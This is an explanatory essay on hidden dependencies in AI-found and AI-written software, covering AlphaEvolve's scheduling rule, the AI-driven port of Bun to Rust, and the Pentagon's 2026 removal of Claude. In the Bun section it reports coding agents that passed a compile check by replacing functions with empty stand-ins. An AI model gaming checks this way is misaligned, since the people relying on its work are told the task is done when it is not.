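Another approach is to run the search again whenever conditions change. NASA Tech Briefs (2004) describes this idea for spacecraft, whose electronics would redesign themselves in operation to cope with extreme heat and cold. This works as long as the optimizer is on board, but removing it later would leave a circuit fitted to the last conditions it had met.

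### AlphaEvolve and a rule that people can read

Google DeepMind (2025) announced AlphaEvolve, a more recent optimizer that works on programs instead of wiring. It combines large language models with an evolutionary search. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), people supply instructions, some starting code and an evaluator that scores programs. The language models write modified versions, and the system runs and scores them, then adds only the correct, high-scoring ones to the pool for the next round.

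The loop is much like Thompson's, except that a language model proposes the changes instead of random bit flips producing them. Unlike his circuit, the product is source code that an engineer can read.

One such program is a rule for Borg, the system that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centers. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that when a job arrives, the rule scores each machine on how well the job would fit there. Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that the rule had been in use for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. The figure comes from Google, and trade press accounts repeat it. There is no particular reason to doubt it, but no outsider has the data to check it.

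Google DeepMind also said that people can interpret readable code, debug it, predict what it will do and deploy it easily. A neural network could score machines too, but it would use a mass of numerical weights that nobody can go through line by line. If a readable rule sends a job to the wrong machine, an engineer can find the line responsible and change it.

Withdrawing AlphaEvolve would also be easy in one sense, because Borg can keep using the rule without it. Google could also return to an older rule, provided it kept one, but would lose the 0.7% of capacity it recovered. That loss might be more disruptive than it sounds if planners have since filled that capacity with work.

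### What the code leaves out

Readable code shows what a rule computes, but it may not show why that is useful or in what environment. For example, anyone can understand this invented one-line rule: *put the job on the machine that will then have closest to 4 GB of free memory per free processor core*.

Suppose a job arrives that needs 2 cores and 16 GB. Machine A has 10 cores and 48 GB free, and machine B has 10 cores and 40 GB. Machine A would be left with 4 GB per core and B with 3, so the rule picks A. Whether this was a good choice depends on the jobs that come next:

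| Each later job needs | Later jobs that fit if A was picked | Later jobs that fit if B was picked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 core and 4 GB | 18 | 16 |
| 1 core and 6 GB | 11 | 12 |

The number 4 is right because past jobs happened to need about 4 GB of memory per core. A search that ran on past jobs would arrive at 4 without recording this reason, and an engineer reading the rule would see only the number. If customers start to run programs that need more memory per core, the rule will waste capacity even though it still runs as written.

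AlphaEvolve's real rule came from a similar setting. VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaEvolve* reports that Google scored candidates in a simulator of its data centers based on historical workloads. The simulator contains no soldering iron for a rule to depend on, but a rule could depend on regularities in the old workloads or on mistakes in the simulator. More than a year of savings in real data centers makes a serious simulator mistake unlikely. The savings are weaker evidence that the rule doesn't depend on regularities in the old workloads, since workloads may not have changed much in that time.

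*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve on a problem in geometry. It argues that the meaning of what AlphaEvolve finds is inseparable from the test set, the available inputs, the scoring details and the stopping rule. If so, an organization that keeps the program but discards the evaluator has lost part of the explanation.

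Rules written by people have the same weakness. *Network Aware Compute and Memory Allocation in Optically Composable Data Centres* (2022) compares a scheduler trained by machine learning with several hand-written ones on different network layouts. The trained scheduler came first on every layout, but the ranking of the hand-written ones changed from layout to layout. The paper attributes this to assumptions their designers had built in, for example that it helps to keep a job's resources close together. One can often ask a human designer what the assumptions were, but whoever inherits an evolved rule has to work them out from the code and the tests.

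The surroundings also include other algorithms. Google Research's *Solving virtual machine puzzles* describes another method that Google has deployed on Borg. It ranks machines partly by machine-learned predictions of how long their current jobs will run. If two such methods work on the same machines, the results of each depend partly on where the other puts its jobs, and reading either program alone would not reveal that.

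Google DeepMind calls its scheduling rule simple, but according to VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, the system that found it can produce programs of several hundred lines. Programs that long raise the same problem as AI-written applications, where perhaps nobody has understood the code even though anyone can read it.

### Unexplained is not the same as dependent

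Press accounts tend to treat strange designs as fragile. The experimenters chose to reward any strong signal, and the radio circuit produced one, but Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) said that "it cheated". Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021) calls the apparently unnecessary parts of the tone circuit essential, which is true of one unconnected cell but considerably exaggerates the importance of those whose effect took minutes to see. Thompson was busy with a different project while the search ran, although Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* pictures "the machine's master" watching his creations develop.

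Showing that a design depends on something requires changing that thing and seeing the result change. The clamped cells, the unplugged oscilloscope and the two dead chips all provide this kind of evidence, but an engineer's puzzlement over a design doesn't show that it has a hidden dependency.

Similar confusion surrounds AlphaEvolve. *ResearchEVO* (2026), a paper that introduces a rival system, describes Google's scheduling rule and chip layouts as black-box improvements, which directly contradicts what Google DeepMind says about the rule. Both sides are promoting a product. They may also mean different things, since engineers can follow every step of a calculation without knowing why it works better than the alternatives.

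Users of AlphaEvolve's record-setting method for multiplying matrices have little need to know why it is so good, even if the same paper is right that no human can explain it. A mathematician can multiply out the formulas and confirm that they always give the right answer, on any computer and at any temperature. The method depends on almost nothing, whereas the one-line scheduling rule above depends on what customers will run next year, even though the rule itself is perfectly clear.

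Chip design probably lies between Thompson's circuit and Google's scheduling rule. Google has adopted some of AlphaEvolve's chip design proposals, according to Tech Brew (2025). Most automated circuit design takes place in simulation, as Whitley and colleagues note, because manufacturers need a design that works on every copy of a chip. Simulation excludes the effects that Thompson's circuit exploited, at least where the simulator is accurate.

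Optimized parts of industrial and scientific processes have less protection. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve improved a program that corrects DNA sequencing errors, which led to 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants. Such a program is fitted to the mistakes that particular instruments make. It may or may not work as well on the next generation of instruments, and the laboratory would have to run known samples through both generations to find out.

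## Software written by AI: the Bun port and what its developers understand

Google's scheduling rule is a small piece of code that AI found by testing many candidates. Far more AI-written code comes from systems that write what a developer asks for, and at some companies these systems now write most of the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company that sells business software. At the beginning of 2024, hardly any of the company's pull requests (sets of changes that developers propose to add to a program) carried its label for AI-written work. By April 2026, about 90% did.

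The company applies this label itself, and outsiders cannot check how it does so. The figure for public code is much lower. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organizations and found traces of AI tools in 17% of pull requests by the end of the period it covered. This is a minimum, because AI-written code can lack such traces.

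Bun, a widely used programming tool, is a good case for studying what people know about AI-written code, because its creator has described in detail how AI rewrote it, the code is public, and users have been reporting what broke.

### A million new lines in 11 days

Bun runs JavaScript and TypeScript programs outside a web browser. People download it more than 22 million times a month. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, runs on it, and Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025.

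Jarred Sumner wrote the first version of Bun in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory themselves. JavaScript releases memory automatically, and Bun has to mix the two approaches. His team kept fixing crashes and leaks that occurred because the code released memory too early, twice or not at all. Rust releases much of its memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many of these mistakes before the program can run.

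Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how he moved the whole program to Rust in May 2026. The Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. He used about 50 workflows, which were automated loops that handed out tasks to copies of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. At the peak, 64 copies worked at once. The job went roughly like this:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide. Agents then went through every data field, worked out how long its memory had to last, and recorded the answers in a table.
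2. The agents translated three files as a trial, then all 1,448.
3. They fixed about 16,000 errors that stopped the new code from compiling.
4. They worked through the failing tests until the whole suite passed on all six platforms.

For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code and at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the first agent's reasoning. Sumner separated the roles because he found Claude, like human programmers, too ready to accept its own work.

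He merged the result on May 14, 11 days after the start. It added just over a million lines. He puts the cost of the AI at about $165,000 and estimates that three engineers who knew Bun well would have needed a year.

Sumner was the only supervisor. He read the workflows' output and compared a lot of the Zig and Rust code side by side. He could not have read all the code, because that would have meant reading more than 90,000 lines a day. When something went wrong, he usually changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

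Sumner works for Anthropic, and the port is good publicity for Claude, so outside evidence is useful. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) searched the copy of Claude Code on his own computer and found the version number of a Bun release that was not yet public. This supports Sumner's claim that Claude Code had been using the Rust version since June. Sumner's other claim, that barely anyone noticed the switch, is harder to check.

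### What the tests could check

Bun's developers wrote their tests in TypeScript. The tests examine Bun from the outside, so the same tests could run on both the Zig and Rust versions. On Linux, 60,624 tests made almost 1.4 million individual checks.

The last Zig version also still exists, and anyone can run it next to the new one. Software engineers therefore have a perfect reference sample, while the Fogbank team would at best have had to take one out of an old warhead. Prisma, a company that runs its customers' programs on Bun, compared the two versions using a script known to leak memory. Memory use passed 900 MiB after about 96 rounds on the Zig version, but peaked at roughly 118 MiB over 4,096 rounds on the Rust version. This is good evidence from a user with a stake in the result, but Prisma was looking for faults it had already met.

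The test suite has the same weakness as the bakery's logbook. When the suite passed, Sumner knew only that the Rust version was acceptable in the cases somebody had thought to test.

The agents' literal translation may have been the more important protection. Sumner wanted the Rust to look as if a machine had converted the Zig line by line, and he put off tidying it. A literal copy preserves behavior that nobody has tested or even noticed, much as a visitor to a laboratory can pick up an important habit without knowing it.

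Agents can also pass a check without doing what the person wanted. When Sumner told them to get every part of the program to compile, some of them replaced the troublesome functions with empty stand-ins, which compiled. The circuits that passed an oscillator test by picking up radio signals were a similar case. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

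In May, Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reported complaints that the project had altered some tests so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner says that it skipped or deleted none. Both could be true, because a developer can change what a test expects without skipping or deleting it, and sometimes should. One of Bun's tests, for example, fed it a file with 25,000 levels of nesting and expected an error. The Rust version used less memory per level and could read the file, so it failed the test, which had made a limit of the old program a requirement.

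Since the merge, the team has added a fuzzer, a program that generates strange inputs and checks for failures. It has run Bun's parsers, which read files and code, 100 billion times, leading to about 15 proposed fixes. A fuzzer can reveal dependencies that nobody suspected, but it mostly detects crashes and would usually miss a wrong answer that looks reasonable.

### What broke

By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, meaning things that had worked in the Zig version and failed in the Rust one. The team had fixed all of them. Most came from lines that looked the same in both languages but did different things. He describes four:

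| Zig version | Rust version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A check also registers a file for live updates | Release builds leave out the check, and the registration with it | Live updates fail in some React projects |
| A stray last byte in some text has no effect | The stray byte stops the program | Bun crashes on text it used to read |
| Long filenames go into blocks of 2,048 | The blocks hold 64, a temporary value | Large projects run out of room |
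| Color codes take effect before Bun inserts the text | Color codes take effect afterward | A stray letter appears after package names |

The first one resembles Fogbank most closely. An assertion checks that something is true at a certain point in a program and stops the program if it isn't. It normally does nothing else, but one assertion in Bun's code also contained the instruction that added a file to the list for live updates. In Zig, that instruction ran in every build. The agents translated the line into a Rust assertion that exists only in debug builds, which developers use to find faults. The debug version therefore worked, but the version for users skipped the instruction.

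Anyone reading the Zig line quickly would have thought it was only a check, just as the makers of Fogbank thought their purification step was only for cleaning. In both cases, a later step depended on a side effect of the earlier one. Whoever wrote the Zig line may have known this, though, so the dependency was probably undocumented rather than unknown. It was also much easier to find than Fogbank's, because the team could read both versions of the code and see where they differed.

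Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, later complained of "abuse of assertions" in Bun's old code. He may have meant other lines, but his complaint applies to this one. A human team could easily have made the same translation mistake.

The agent that wrote the temporary value behind the filename limit left a comment saying it was a stand-in until a later phase. Nobody replaced it in time, so the limit fell from 8.4 million long filenames to 270,272, and real projects ran into it. The smaller blocks also exposed an old bug in the Zig code, which wrote one place past the end of a list. Almost nobody had previously had enough filenames to trigger it.

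Bun released the Rust version to the public in August, as version 1.4. Two weeks later, *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) labeled 15 of the bugs it fixed as regressions in 1.4.0. They can't all be attributed to the port, because *Bun 1.4* (2026) also introduced many new features and rewrote parts of the networking code. In October, *Bun v1.4.3* (2026) fixed 166 more issues, but that total does not separate new faults from old ones.

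For a program this large, 34 known regressions is not many. Sumner also counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the port fixes. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the port, since the known regressions are only those found so far.

### Hyrum's law

Many of the regressions in 1.4.0 were discovered because they broke other people's software. This general problem is known as Hyrum's law, after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright. It holds that once a program has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviors, whether or not they are documented.

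Here is an invented example in the language Python. The function takes a list of names and removes the repeats:

```python
# Old version
def unique(names):
    result = []
    for name in names:
        if name not in result:
            result.append(name)
    return result

# Tidy rewrite
def unique(names):
    return list(set(names))
```

The rewrite is shorter and usually faster, and it returns the same names. Both versions pass the project's only test, which calls the function with "Mo, Al, Mo", sorts the result and checks that it is "Al, Mo".

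The old version also happens to return the names in the order in which they first appeared. Nobody promised this or tested for it. But a programmer at another company has a list of everyone who edited a document, oldest edit first, and uses the function to find its author:

```python
author = unique(editors)[0]
```

The old version always returns Mo as the author of a document edited by Mo, Al and Mo. The new one may return Mo or Al, because a Python set doesn't keep its contents in order, and the result can change from one run to the next. A programmer who tries it once and gets Mo will see no sign of the problem.

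A careful reviewer, human or AI, might notice the missing order but would have to see the other company's code, which is probably private, to know whether it matters.

Bun has had cases of this kind. When a user built an executable without choosing a location, older versions put it in the folder where the user was working, but version 1.4.0 put it next to the source code. Either location is reasonable, but any script that collected the file from the old one would have stopped working. The graphics library three.js broke because it converted to text a list that contained itself. Older versions of Bun treated the loop as empty, while 1.4.0 kept following it until it ran out of space.

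Version 1.4.1 restored the old behavior in both cases. If the team also added tests, both behaviors are now written requirements, like the impurity in Fogbank.

Most behaviors of a program matter to very few people, though Hyrum's law can make every change sound dangerous. Developers who preserved every behavior could never fix a bug. The law also doesn't identify which behaviors matter, so maintainers have to find out by reading their users' code, where they can, or by changing something and waiting for complaints.

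### What the developers understand

The computer scientist Peter Naur argued decades ago that a program is both its source code and a theory in its developers' minds about what the program does, why it does it that way and how it can change. A team accumulates cognitive debt when its software grows faster than this shared theory. Every simple change may then break something else. The deeper problem is that nobody can explain how the parts are meant to fit together, though the team will often blame messy code at first.

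By this measure, Bun was in a fairly good position on the day of the port. Sumner says that anyone who understands the Zig code also understands the Rust, because the structure is the same. That seems right for his own team, though it will become less true as they tidy the code. The shared structure is less helpful to a newcomer who never knew the Zig version.

The pace of changes since then is more of a concern. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen counted about 15,800 changes by an account called robobun during one month of the summer, and 790 by Sumner. He also quotes Sumner saying that most of Bun's pull requests now come from "Claude prompting Claude", whereas six months earlier they came from people prompting Claude. More than 5,000 pull requests were open.

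Piirainen, a Bun user who had lost patience with repeated missed release dates, wrote just before version 1.4 came out. By his figures, robobun makes more than 500 changes a day, which is more than a small team can think carefully about. Many of those changes may never reach a release, and the figures don't show that the team has lost its understanding of Bun. If the team had to stop using AI, it would still have a working program but would have to maintain it much more slowly.

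Bun is only one project, and its owner is unusual. The company that He and colleagues studied is more ordinary, though keener on AI than most. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told the engineers to double their merged pull requests per person within 12 months. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests over 28 months. They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and adjusted for changes over the same months among developers whose AI use had not changed.

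Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and rose further as they used it more. The company approached its target in the tenth month. The share of changes that developers later undid and the number of follow-up fixes both stayed flat. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

The flat rate is reassuring about ordinary mistakes, because it means that AI did not make the average change noticeably worse, at least in ways the company discovered during the study. The number of reversals can still grow if developers make more changes. At a hypothetical reversal rate of 2%, going from 1,000 pull requests a month to 2,000 would raise reversals from 20 to 40.

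How often developers undo changes is weak evidence about hidden dependencies. Developers undo a change when it causes trouble, and a hidden dependency causes no trouble until something around it changes. The old purification process at Y-12 would have done very well on this measure for 14 years.

The study also found that the gain was concentrated in the company's newer code repositories and barely present in the old ones. Perhaps the old code has more undocumented dependencies, so developers have to be careful however fast the AI writes. It may also just have needed fewer new features. The study can't separate these explanations.

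Code review suffered most. Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. Automated reviewers soon covered more of them than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. This matters because a reviewer who reads a change and asks about it can catch mistakes and also learns why the change was made, and may remember the reason after the author has left.

Evidence from public projects partly supports this. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI were reviewed by someone other than their author. For those with traces, the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few heavy users probably account for it. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the rate fell below 30%.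 It was already only about 50% for the same group in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so AI does not explain all of the difference.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people made with AI in the projects it covered were closed without any explicit review. About two-thirds came from contributors who did not own the code they were changing. These went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, though one would expect projects to check them more closely.

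None of these studies measured what anyone understood. Experiments on learning come closer, although they usually test general skill rather than knowledge of a particular program. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) had people solve logic puzzles in three rounds, with simulated AI help available only in the second. People asked for help more often when it was cheaper. Those who asked did worse in the last round than those who had not. Some may have asked because they found the puzzles hard, though the first round gives some idea of each person's initial skill.

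*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes this as a common result. In controlled experiments, AI repeatedly improves people's work while they have it but leaves their unaided ability no better, or worse, depending heavily on how the help is designed. The paper warns that this does not prove AI is eroding learning on a large scale. Experiments are too small to show that, and workplace records, though large enough, measure what people produce rather than what they learn. The software company's records, for example, can show that 802 developers wrote more code, but not how many could explain it.

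### Fogbank as a warning to programmers

Programmers were using Fogbank as a warning before AI wrote much of their code. In *Chasing Fogbank*, Desmond (2016) told the story to the software developers who read *MSDN Magazine*, a Microsoft publication he edited. He compared it to the work before 2000, when programmers came out of retirement to correct dates in billions of lines of old code that most people had forgotten.

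Desmond argued that knowledge about a project starts to fade almost as soon as the work stops, especially once the team breaks up. He suggested writing "revival documentation", with instructions for setting up the system again, but warned that even a large documentation effort would not record everything.

The advice is sound, but the comparison only partly fits Fogbank. Retired programmers could help in 1999 because they had once understood the old code or could work it out again by reading it. Retired engineers could not have told the Fogbank team that the impurity was needed, because they had never known it themselves.

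Desmond assumed a team that had understood its program and then forgotten it. He did not have to consider a team that lets AI write most of its code and so may never have understood the program. In that case, the revival documentation can contain only what the AI can supply.

### Whether the records contain reasons

But an AI agent works in text, so it can leave behind its instructions, its plans, every change it made and the result of every test. NNSA had few records from Y-12 and almost nobody to ask, whereas Sumner's port left a porting guide, a table of memory lifetimes, more than 6,000 recorded changes, the old program and a huge set of tests. A new engineer can also ask an AI to explain any part of the code at any time. If the problem with Fogbank was lost records, software written by AI should be much less likely to have the same problem.

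This objection is largely right about what happened and when. Whether the records also explain why the code is the way it is depends on the question:

| What a later engineer may ask | Where to look | How good the answer is |
|---|---|---|
| What changed, and when? | The history of changes | Complete |
| Why did the agent change it? | Descriptions of changes, plans and logs | Often good, if the team kept them |
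| Why was the old code like that? | Old comments, or people who remember | Patchy |
| What do users rely on? | Tests and past complaints | Only what somebody tested or reported |

The port has a good example of a recorded reason. At one point, Bun calls libuv, a separate library, to close a connection. libuv closes it a moment later and needs a certain piece of memory until then. The first agent's code released that memory immediately. A reviewing agent noticed, and the fix was to leave the release to libuv instead of Rust. Out of context, the new line looks like a memory leak, the kind of bug the port was supposed to remove, and a developer might well delete it. The one-line description of the change explains that it prevents the memory from being used after its release or released twice.

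Few human programmers are this conscientious. If agents consistently write such descriptions and people keep them, AI-written code may be easier to take over than most human-written code.

Recording a reason helps only if someone reads it. The agent that set the temporary limit on filenames wrote down exactly what was wrong with it, and the limit went into the merged program anyway. The rule against long justifications stopped the agents from explaining away bad code, but it may also have discouraged a few explanations that somebody will want in five years.

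Records also contain only the reasons that the agent had. In the example with Mo and Al, a full and accurate log of the rewrite would show the agent replacing five lines with one because the one line was shorter. The order of the names would not appear in the log, because nobody involved had thought of it. Similarly, a record of the assertion's translation would show only that the agent matched a Zig check with a Rust check, presumably following the porting guide.

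Asking an AI to explain the code afterward can do better than this, because the AI may notice something the first agent missed. It could read every public program that uses Bun and list the behaviors they seem to rely on, which no human team would have time for. Its explanation of why somebody wrote an old line is a guess, but engineers can test it. Once they suspect a particular dependency, they can usually change the line, run both versions and compare the results within minutes, whereas the Fogbank team had to make another batch.

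That leaves dependencies that nobody suspects and those in private code that the AI cannot read. It also assumes that the AI is available. Gergely Orosz, who wrote *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, met Sumner while US export controls had made Fable, the model behind the port, unavailable. The Rust code kept running without it. Anyone who wanted to repeat or extend the port in those weeks could have used Sumner's guide and workflows, but only with a different model.

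## The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026

In 2026 the US Department of Defense had to remove Anthropic's models from its systems. Much of the work done with them needed a model every time, unlike Bun's code, which can run without one. Analysts were using Claude to sort intelligence during a war with Iran, and the department had about six months to find another way to do such work.

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. In a statement quoted in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026), it said that a vendor who restricts lawful uses inserts itself into the chain of command and puts troops at risk. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that existing laws were written without anticipating the surveillance AI makes possible,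 and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, but in September an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under a different law.

### The order and the deadline

Most of the early history comes from the August ruling, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 and had a dedicated version, Claude Gov, from March 2025. Talks about a wider deployment began that fall and stalled over the restrictions. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets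 the Pentagon shut a supplier out of sensitive systems. He also warned that he might instead declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Pentagon awards Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million |
| February 27, 2026 | President Trump orders agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon to phase it out; Hegseth announces the supply-chain-risk label |
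| March 5 | Pentagon's chief information officer orders removal within 180 days |
| September 10 | Pentagon's technology chief says about 90% of the work has moved |
| October 5 | Pentagon says it has stopped using Anthropic's products |

Sources disagree about the day of the designation because the Pentagon made it in several steps. Hegseth announced it on February 27 and signed a formal determination on March 3. Anthropic received a letter about it on March 4, and the Pentagon told the public on March 5. According to a court brief by Anthropic (2026), the company did not see one of the determinations until March 19. The deadline is also uncertain, because six months from the announcement ended on August 27, while 180 days from the March 5 memo ended on September 1.

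Hegseth had used two laws at once, which is why the removal could continue after Anthropic won in California. The first defines a supply-chain risk as sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and the California court found that this did not describe Anthropic. The second covers manipulation of a product by any person. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the appeals court counted training Claude not to do certain tasks as manipulation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reported that the same court had already declined in April to suspend the designation.

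In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favored the executive.

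Civilian agencies moved much faster than the Pentagon. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on the day of the order, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the next week. On March 2, three days after the order to stop, the Department of Health and Human Services told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had struggled to make Fogbank, told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's AI.

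These agencies could probably act quickly because most of their staff used Claude as a separate tool. The court documents show when the agencies cut off access but contain little about what stopped working afterward.

### What Claude did inside Maven

The hardest part of the Pentagon's task was removing Claude from Maven Smart System, its main platform for organizing intelligence, which Palantir operates. *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report of October 5 carried by MyJoyOnline, says analysts use Maven to find and organize satellite images, drone footage and other data. They then passed the data to Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying possible targets. Officials often used the technology to write one-page briefs for their superiors.

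In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, described Claude's role as fairly limited. She said it sat on top of existing software, worked more like a chatbot than an independent agent, and had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon.

The Pentagon was nevertheless about to rely more on Maven. On March 23, Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026) reported that the department was making Maven a "program of record", which would make it easier for the whole military to adopt, and that Maven still used Claude to analyze data.

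Five things needed replacing or redoing:

| What relied on Claude | The work involved | Early estimate of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a model | Install another model on the classified network | Minutes |
| Prompts and workflows | Rewrite them, and rebuild parts of Maven | Unknown |
| Data inputs | Connect the new model to the same sources | None given |
| Security certification | Test and approve the changed system | Months, or 12 to 18 months |
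| Users' habits | Learn where the new model goes wrong | Much longer than the swap |

Installing a model is simple, according to Scientific American's source close to Palantir, and the Pentagon had done it before. Anthropic cannot update a deployed Claude model like ordinary software, so each new version is a complete replacement that the department and its cloud providers have to test before use.

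Anthropic also had no way to switch off a deployed model, so the Pentagon could keep Claude running for as long as it chose. This made the withdrawal much less disruptive than a sudden failure of supply. But Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, so it could not provide a list of everything that relied on Claude. The Pentagon had to ask its contractors to assess and report their own reliance.

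The workflows, which are series of automated tasks, were harder. Reuters reported on March 4 that Maven used multiple prompts and workflows built with Claude Code. CNA's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* reports that, according to one of Reuters' sources, Palantir would have to replace Claude with another model and rebuild parts of its software. Reuters could not determine how long this would take.

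A workflow can rely on Claude in two ways. If Claude Code wrote an ordinary program that sorts files by date, the program will keep working after Claude is removed, although its maintainers may not fully understand the code. If the program sends each file to Claude for a summary, it will stop working until someone supplies another model. Reuters did not say how many of Maven's workflows relied on Claude in each way, and one workflow could do both.

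Data inputs have received little public attention. Scientific American mentions enormous data pipelines behind Claude and says staff had to disconnect each integration separately. A replacement needs permission to read the same material, and the programs that deliver it have to send it in a form the new model can handle.

Contractors worried most about certification. Reuters reported on March 19, in a story that Military Times carried, that one contractor thought recertifying systems built on Anthropic's products could take months. Joe Saunders, the chief executive of the security contractor RunSafe Security, said that certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. Kahn told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes "months and months and months".

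Users then had to change their habits. After months with Claude, an analyst has some idea which requests it handles badly and which answers need a second look. Kahn worried that after the switch, people would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. The heaviest users had the most to relearn, because they had built the most customized workflows. Little of this tacit knowledge is likely to be in a manual, and some of it loses its value when the model is removed because it applies only to that model.

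### Why a prompt can fail on another model

No prompt spells out everything its author wants. The model fills the gaps in ways that depend on its training, so models trained differently fill them differently. One may answer in a table and another in sentences. They may also differ in how readily they guess, how much they leave out of a summary, and what they refuse to do.

People usually settle on a prompt's wording by trial and error, testing each version on the model they are using. Like the single chip in Thompson's search, the model stays the same throughout, so the trials provide no direct information about how the prompt will work on another model.

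Suppose a supply office receives short reports from its depots. The office prompts the model to extract the number of crates of filters from each report. A small program adds up the numbers and sends any answer that isn't a number to a clerk.

| Report | Old model's answer | New model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| "12 crates of filters arrived" | 12 | 12 |
| "Several crates of filters arrived" | unclear | 3 |

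With the old model, the clerk saw "unclear", phoned the depot and learned that there were 9 crates, so the total was 21. The new model outputs a guess of 3, which the program adds to 12, recording a total of 15. No error message appears, and nobody phones the depot.

The office had relied on the old model's tendency not to guess. Nobody had asked for this in the prompt, and the clerk may have supposed that the program was deciding which reports to send on. Both models would pass a test that used only reports with clear numbers. Adding "write *unclear* if the report gives no exact number" to the prompt would probably fix the problem, but somebody has to notice the missing phone calls first.

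Such differences are more likely to matter in long workflows. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each prompt has a 98% chance of working as well on the new model as on the old, and that the prompts fail independently. The chance that all the prompts in a 20-prompt workflow work as well as before is then 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. About a third of such workflows would need some repair, even though almost every prompt works. Real failures tend to share causes, such as a new model that always writes dates differently, so the damage would be more concentrated and usually easier to find.

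The court record contains a small real example of two models treating the same kind of request differently. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude instead of Claude Gov, and the model refused some of its prompts. These refusals were at least visible, unlike the wrong total in the supply office, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to resolve the problem. Although both versions were called Claude and came from the same company, an agency could not assume that what worked on one would work on the other.

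The best protection is to run both models on the same inputs and compare the answers. The Pentagon was well placed to do this because a deployed Claude model does not change on its own, which gave the department a stable reference for six months. Its evaluators also already compared new models with earlier results and with human answers. It is not public whether Palantir and the users' own teams did the same for each workflow. After the department removed Claude, they could compare a new model only with whatever Claude answers they had saved.

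### Forecasts and what happened

Hegseth promised in February that the six months would allow a "seamless transition". Lockheed Martin, a defense contractor, expected "minimal impacts" because no part of its work depended on a single supplier of language models. The people Reuters interviewed in March were much less optimistic.

An official said that staff were in some cases already using Microsoft Excel to do by hand what Claude had done, such as querying large datasets, and called the change wasteful. Developers were frustrated at losing Claude Code and the agents they had built to sift data. A Pentagon technologist said that some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still building workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to delay, hoping for a settlement before the deadline.

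The official transition also started slowly. In mid-March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to begin moving operations in Iran off Anthropic's products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems in June.

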